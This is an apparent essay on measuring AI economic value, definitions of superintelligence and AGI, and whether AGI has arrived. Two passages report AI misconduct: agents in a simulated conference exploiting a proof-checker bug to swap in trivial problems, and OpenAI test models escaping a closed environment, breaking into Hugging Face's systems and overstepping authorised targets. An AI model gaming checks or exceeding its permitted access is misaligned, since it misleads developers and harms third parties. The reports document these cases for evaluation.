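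For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. These are judgments, and two experts agree only 71% of the time. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Ties made up 14 points of that, so experts preferred the AI's work to the professional's 60% of the time.

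The Remote Labor Index gives very different results. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made it from 240 freelance projects that people had completed, most of them bought on Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The index excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work that can only be evaluated after a long wait, such as improving a website's search ranking (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

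The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. On the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra is at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240.

Some of this progress comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham point out that early agents had an hour per project and little of the necessary software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. Even so, agents can still fail in basic ways. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An automated grader built for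 the index missed enough problems of this kind to overstate the success of two new models by a factor of two to three, so people still do the grading.

The gap between 74% on GDPval and 21% on the Remote Labor Index has several likely causes. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index has more work involving images, video and 3D models. Its freelance projects also take people longer, 29 hours on average, but length does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. The AI models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that take people many hours.

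Mazeika and colleagues also show that the result on a single set of projects depends on the measure. Their main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects completed. "Dollars earned" adds up the original prices of those completed projects. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if a buyer uses the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, for each project. Suppose an AI completes a $200 project for $10 and fails at an $800 one. Its automation rate is 50%, and it has earned $200, or 20% of the available dollars. The cost of both projects falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19%. In the real index, half the projects cost $200 or less, so an AI that completed only the cheaper half would earn at most about a sixth of the money.

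People also disagree about which work counts as valuable. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject shares of GDP as a guide because they expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few fields where the best models are worth their high cost. Their test covers chip design, cybersecurity, finance and eight other fields, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch in November 2026. GDPx measures what the most advanced AI might be worth to its buyers. That is reasonable to measure, but it is further from the Charter's "most economically valuable work".

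These tests are unlikely to show a clear day on which AI passes the halfway mark. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, gradual improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If improvement is gradual, the date of AGI under OpenAI's definition would depend heavily on the threshold a tester chose.

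### Why a high score need not replace workers

These tests leave out much of a worker's job. In GDPval, the AI receives all the information it needs in one prompt and produces one result. At work, people often have to discover what the problem is, ask colleagues for missing facts and change the plan when a client objects. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

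Checking an AI's work can use up much of the time the AI saves. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours and reviewing an AI's attempt takes one. If the expert can use 74% of the attempts and has to redo the rest, the average time is 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours. That is a large saving, but the company still needs the expert. At a success rate of 21%, the average is about 6.5 hours, and the AI is hardly worth using. These figures assume the reviewer catches every mistake. In law or medicine, the harm from one missed error could outweigh all the time saved.

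The price of the AI matters too, although it is falling quickly. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models up to $50 per project. If every attempt cost that much and one in five succeeded, each accepted project would cost $250, more than the $200 a typical project in the index cost when a person did it. But on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost per task, according to *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Sol* (杨, 2026).

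Results from a real workplace support some caution. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability.

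A low score on the Remote Labor Index does not mean workers' jobs are safe either, because the index requires work as good as a professional's, while a shop owner may accept a worse poster for almost nothing. Freelancers are especially exposed because a client who makes the poster with a chatbot never advertises the job. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less, and Huxiu reports that entry-level projects there fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

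Companies also attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* quotes this count. It depends on the reasons employers give, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

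## Definitions and limits of superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. His definition covers three forms: a system that is faster than a human mind, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better than a human does.

### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is an emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, and a one-second pause in a conversation would feel like nearly three hours. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

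A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Companies and scientific fields are weak versions of this. Collective superintelligence works best on problems that can be divided, such as searching a large program for security flaws, because its members can work at the same time and check each part separately. It works less well on tasks that can't be divided. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people at ordinary speed would be only a little quicker than one.

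A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would presumably still not learn algebra. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to describe because nobody can give an example of an idea that people are unable to have.

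Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the other two, because a fast mind or a large group could do the research needed to design a better mind. This assumes that enough human-level work adds up to something better, which readers disputed in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*. One had counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so total progress had hardly changed. This reader blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others discover. Another, who had done graphene experiments, replied that the easy discoveries were gone and that each experiment was much harder than the last.

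An organisational problem and a dwindling supply of easy discoveries could each explain the trend, and they have different implications for AI. A group of AI systems that shared everything they learned might avoid the organisational problem, but it would still run out of easy discoveries.

### DeepMind's threshold

Bostrom's definition does not specify how large the gap must be or which people to compare the system with. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a more specific standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, working with the technology and written knowledge of 2010. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If there were 20,000 experts, the system would have to outperform 200,000 years of expert labour within a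 year. It would have to do this for virtually every kind of task, which rules out specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

Genewein and colleagues compare an AI, however many copies of it are running, with the best that any group of people could achieve. They use groups because a single AI may run as millions of copies, as chatbots already do, and it is hard to say whether these are one individual or a crowd. This standard is stricter than the top level of the Levels of AGI grid, which only requires a system to outperform every individual.

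The definition fixes the experts' technology at the 2010 level because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could equal any machine by building a superintelligence and having it solve the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could no longer improve its results by helping it. They rejected this definition partly because it could be a far higher standard, since people can use AI to improve their own work. They also thought it might wrongly suggest that people would no longer matter, when people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

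Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody could run DeepMind's comparison as a test, because it would take thousands of experts and many years. In a few fields, the history of human research provides a rough substitute. Mathematicians tried for decades to find out whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and AI has now constructed a proof that they can when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. This may be comparable to outperforming a whole research field on one problem, but the definition requires outperforming almost every field.

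### The Legg-Hutter measure

The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's case is that he says little about what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter had already proposed a definition that does not refer to people in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula. Both later worked on the DeepMind report, which uses the measure as its theoretical background.

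In their framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The framework can describe almost any game, test or job.

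An agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that produces observations and rewards in response to actions |
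| E | All environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Suppose there are only two environments. One is a game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, and its shortest program is 3 bits long. The other is chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) One agent is a perfect chess program that can do nothing else. The other is a simple learner that soon learns the first game but always loses at chess.

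| Environment | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation game (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess (10 bits) | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.001** | **0.11** |

The chess program scores 1/8 × 0 + 1/1,024 × 1, or about 0.001. The learner scores 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/1,024 × 0, or about 0.11, more than a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter intend this kind of result, and they rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

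The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that expects the simple pattern will usually do better under this measure because simple environments count for more.

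The formula puts no limit on an agent's resources, so an impossibly large table of prepared answers could score as well as a system that reasons. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are interested only in performance. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares their definition with a rival one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The table would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition because it needs unlimited resources.

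### AIXI

Hutter had earlier described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with a list of every computable environment, each with the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers the weight of environments that made the observation unlikely and raises the weight of the others. Then it works out how much reward each possible plan would bring in each environment, averages the results using the current weights, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average.

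In the example above, AIXI would begin with 128 times as much weight on the alternation game as on chess, and the first few observations would show which game it was in. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because a plan that includes trying something new has a higher expected reward if doing so is likely to reveal a way to get more reward later.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for the job requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all the ones that do. Even if K were known, considering every possible future would take far too much calculation. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the simplest versions need very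 rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

The universal intelligence measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it is computable only in the limit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the measure's infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This version can be computed, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, just as someone had to choose the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

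AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is itself not computable. A real AI runs on chips that someone could switch off, and AIXI cannot fully account for such a fact about itself. Genewein and colleagues say that a recent extension of the theory addresses this.

### Which worlds should count?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But that amount can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 2 bits and the alternation game takes 9. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.002.

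Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero and the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also show how a bad choice could ruin AIXI's behaviour. Its initial weights might imply that any departure from a certain routine would probably lead to zero reward forever. AIXI would then keep to the routine as long as the rewards were reasonably high, and never discover that the prediction was wrong. When guessing the next binary digit, for example, it could stay with a routine that is right a third of the time, although random guesses would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but they know of no successful way to define a natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

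Genewein and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection. People want AI that is useful in this world, and an average over all computable worlds may be a poor measure of that. Legg and Hutter even suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory information. If so, a system could outscore every human without being superintelligent in any sense that matters to its users.

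The obvious remedy, counting only worlds like ours, requires someone to decide which worlds those are. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) also reject the preference for simplicity, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Yet the measure needs some preference. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight, and Legg and Hutter avoid this result only because they use unequal weights.

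The measure is therefore poorly suited to assessing real systems. Genewein and colleagues instead use it to support the more modest idea that intelligence lies on a continuous scale that extends well past human level. The objections weaken this idea less, because choosing different worlds or weights would change the order of some agents but give no reason for the scale to end at human level.

### The advantages of digital minds

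Software has several advantages over a brain, and most of them grow as computers improve.

The first is speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. This would not make a digital mind think ten million times faster, because a large model has to do billions of operations to produce a single token. But current models can process several books in seconds, and with more processors they can pursue many lines of reasoning at once.

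An AI system's memory can also grow, whereas a human brain has to fit inside a skull. Models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues think this is far below the technical limit.

Exact copying may matter more than either. It spares each new copy the long education that Gubrud mentioned. A copy can also include the state of an unfinished task, so an operator can pause the work, back it up and continue later.

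Copies can also share experience. Each can train on records of what the others did, and identical copies can average the changes that learning makes to their weights. A thousand copies could each spend a day on a different problem and then all benefit from the results. People have to pass on what they learn through speech and writing, which loses much of it. But records also have gaps. A recording of a skilled driver shows when the driver braked but may not show why, so a system that learns only from the recording may brake at the wrong times.

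Finally, a program can move to a newer computer, sometimes without stopping, or spread over several machines, so a hardware failure need not end it.

Biology also has some advantages. Analogue computing, which works with continuous signals as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form compact, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that exchange data in bulk may have less need for such ideas, although training on human writing seems to give them many. Copying a model also copies its flaws, so if one copy misreads a clause in a contract, a thousand copies will probably misread it the same way.

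### The limits of any intelligence

Physics limits how fast information can travel, how much can fit in a given space, and how little energy a calculation can use. Light takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, that would feel like 11 minutes. A very fast mind would therefore have to be compact or have long delays between its parts.

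Many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four of trials. If AI reduced the thinking time to nothing, the project would still take four years and be only 2.5 times as fast. An AI might choose better trials, run more of them at once, or simulate some of them. But Genewein and colleagues list living organisms, the weather and whole economies among the things that may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. This is a problem for their own threshold, which requires a system to finish in a tenth of the experts' ten years. If unavoidable experiments take longer than that, no system could meet the threshold, however intelligent. The speed requirement can therefore apply only to problems that mostly involve thinking.

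Building things is also slow. A superintelligence could design a chip factory in an hour but would still need land, machines, materials and energy to build it. Some things it could describe may be physically impossible to make.

Other limits come from the amount of calculation a problem needs. If a problem has *n* yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, each additional choice doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Perfect chess is out of reach because there are too many possible games to search, but chess programs still beat every human by using good approximations. We therefore can't infer much about how well an AI could do in practice from a proof that a problem is hard in the worst case. Some supposed limits are also unproven. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems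 have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems.

Mathematical logic sets firmer limits. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and this limit applies to a superintelligence too.

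Ignorance can also remain after any amount of thinking. Dominitz and Manski give the example of missing data. Suppose a survey asks people whether they support a new law, 60% reply, and half of those say yes. The true level of support could be anywhere from 30% (if everyone who didn't reply opposes the law) to 70% (if they all support it). A survey a thousand times larger with the same response rate would leave the same range. Real response rates can be much lower, and were often below 2% in recent US election polls. Medicine has a version of this problem that no survey can fix, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

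Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current approach to AI will outperform people at such problems. They show convincingly that more data of the same kind will not help an AI, but it would not help people either. The range narrows only with a different kind of data, such as official records, or with assumptions about the people who did not reply. An AI could still be better than a human statistician at finding such records and recognising weak assumptions.

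These limits rule out a mind that knows everything or can do anything. It is still unclear whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or make fusion power cheap, because nobody knows how close people already are to the limits in those fields.

### Would progress stop at the human level?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. The argument for groups requires no breakthrough beyond AGI. If a company could run a million systems, each as good as a typical expert and ten times as fast, it would have the labour of ten million experts, working day and night. It would have a superintelligence of Bostrom's first two kinds, provided the work could be divided and the copies could cooperate. Money or computing power might run out first, but there is no reason for that to happen just as AI reached the human level.

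Individual systems have also passed human level in some fields without any obvious pause. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the world champion, and GPT-6 Astra scored well above the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3.

It is less certain that a single system would go far beyond people in every field. A chess program can learn from games against itself, with the rules determining who won, whereas language models learn first from human writing. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, suggests that this could create an "abstraction barrier": models would recombine human concepts very quickly but could not discover fundamentally new ones. The report describes a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to derive general relativity without calculus or the concept of electromagnetism.

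However, nobody alive before Newton could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics, so the example shows how much discovery depends on accumulated work and contact with the world, not that machines lack an ability people have. In 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed a fairer test: give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it could find general relativity. He thought the AI systems of 2025 would fail.

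Another obstacle is that developers improve AI by scoring its work, and people may be unable to score work that is beyond them. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof that no person has understood. Some of AI's clearest successes over human experts have been in mathematics, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. History and law have no comparable way to check answers, so progress past the human level may be much slower in those fields.

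Automatic checkers can also fail. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If developers had used the checker's scores for training, they would have rewarded the agents for exploiting the bug, and the results would have looked like progress in mathematics.

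## Has AGI already been built?

Superintelligence is still hypothetical, but several researchers and executives said in 2026 that AGI already exists. Others think that claim is premature, because current models lack abilities that almost every person has. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI, but some is about facts.

### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026, *Nature* published the most detailed argument that AGI has already been built, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in those fields), but do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

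We cannot directly observe another person's understanding. We infer that other people are intelligent from their conversation and the problems they solve, because intelligence best explains that behaviour. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than we ask of other people before calling them intelligent.

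The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the inference from behaviour to intelligence in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that a large enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. This shows that intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour, but Chen and colleagues need behaviour only as evidence. A table covering every message of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could have built such a table, so it cannot explain what real models do.

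Maudlin's other point, which is harder to answer, is that what we know about how a machine was made should affect what we conclude from its answers. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Since developers can train a model on questions like those in a test, solving a problem that nobody has solved before is better evidence.

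In *AI and the human mind*, a reply later published in *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour. He says we do have one for language models, since engineers designed them to predict tokens. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that this known mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behaviour. But no computer program could pass that test, however capable, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains very little about why it gets one proof right and another wrong. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

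Another dispute is whether general intelligence requires agency. Chen and colleagues accept that models do not set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them.

Recent agents can adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them, although people still assign the task. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised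 target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

### What company leaders said

Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived well before 2026. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford made this case in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He defines AGI by generality alone.

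OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This was his personal opinion, not a formal declaration. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making one, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

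Brockman based his case partly on Astra's skill with ordinary software, which it operates through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Astra was much faster, but it still fell well short of a perfect score.

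Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. In July he had said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the term has no fixed meaning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not.

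### Learning

A model's weights are fixed at release, so it does not keep learning from its work as an employee would. An accountant who has spent a year at a company knows which clients pay late and which manager wants every figure checked. This gap has narrowed. An agent can keep such facts in notes, and Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 about as quickly as people do. But nobody has shown that notes can replace a year of practice, especially for skills that are hard to put into words.

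Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, raised a different objection, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. That standard is higher than human level, but models do need far more data than people. Children learn to speak from millions of words, while developers train large models on trillions.

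Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed one year. This is a good answer if AGI means having abilities, but it fails under Chollet's definition, which is about efficient learning. The difference also matters in practice, because many jobs involve situations with few past examples to learn from.

### Originality and the Riemann hypothesis

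Goertzel told Musser in September that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had helped find the proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

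No training text contained this proof, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. That refutes the simplest version of the "stochastic parrot" objection, that language models only recombine patterns in their data and must fail on truly new problems. It is also hard to argue that a typical expert could have found the proof given more time. In February, Chen and colleagues did not claim that AI had reached the highest of their three tiers, but it probably now has, at least in mathematics.

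Alpöge did guide the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other results needed less help. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. In October the company posted solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 of them (about 9%).

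These proofs are strong evidence of depth and originality but weaker evidence of breadth, because mathematics has the unusual advantage that a computer can check the answers. Frontier models also remain uneven across fields, which Epoch AI scores separately. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

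People chose these problems for AI, and models seem much worse at choosing worthwhile questions than at answering them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models may not have known everything METR's staff knew about their own needs, but a new employee would be expected to find that out. Goertzel's complaint therefore still applies to some extent to choosing problems, but much less to solving them.

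### How long a task agents can finish

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's original method assumes a smooth relationship between a task's length and the model's chance of success:

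p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

In 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes (its time horizon), but it reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve fitted to those figures has a slope, *β*, of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an employer can rely on the model for any two-hour job.

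| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week |

The two Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and gave about a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours.

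The figure for Astra comes from METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of task that the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's update added much longer tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it would be 80% on tasks of about seven hours, or one working day.

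The trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

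People fail at long tasks too, but METR's original analysis left out their failed attempts. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A tenfold increase in horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

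So AI can now sustain long work, at least when a computer can check the result. It is less reliable at work that depends on judgment. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. A later version, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at checkable tasks than Claude Fable 5.1, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Likewise, no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch's trial on its own office work.

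### Bodies and groups

General-purpose robots are well behind language models, so an AI that can fill in a tax form can't necessarily do physical work such as fixing a sink. According to 龙, Altman said in July that robotics was still two or three years away from the mass adoption that ChatGPT brought to chatbots.

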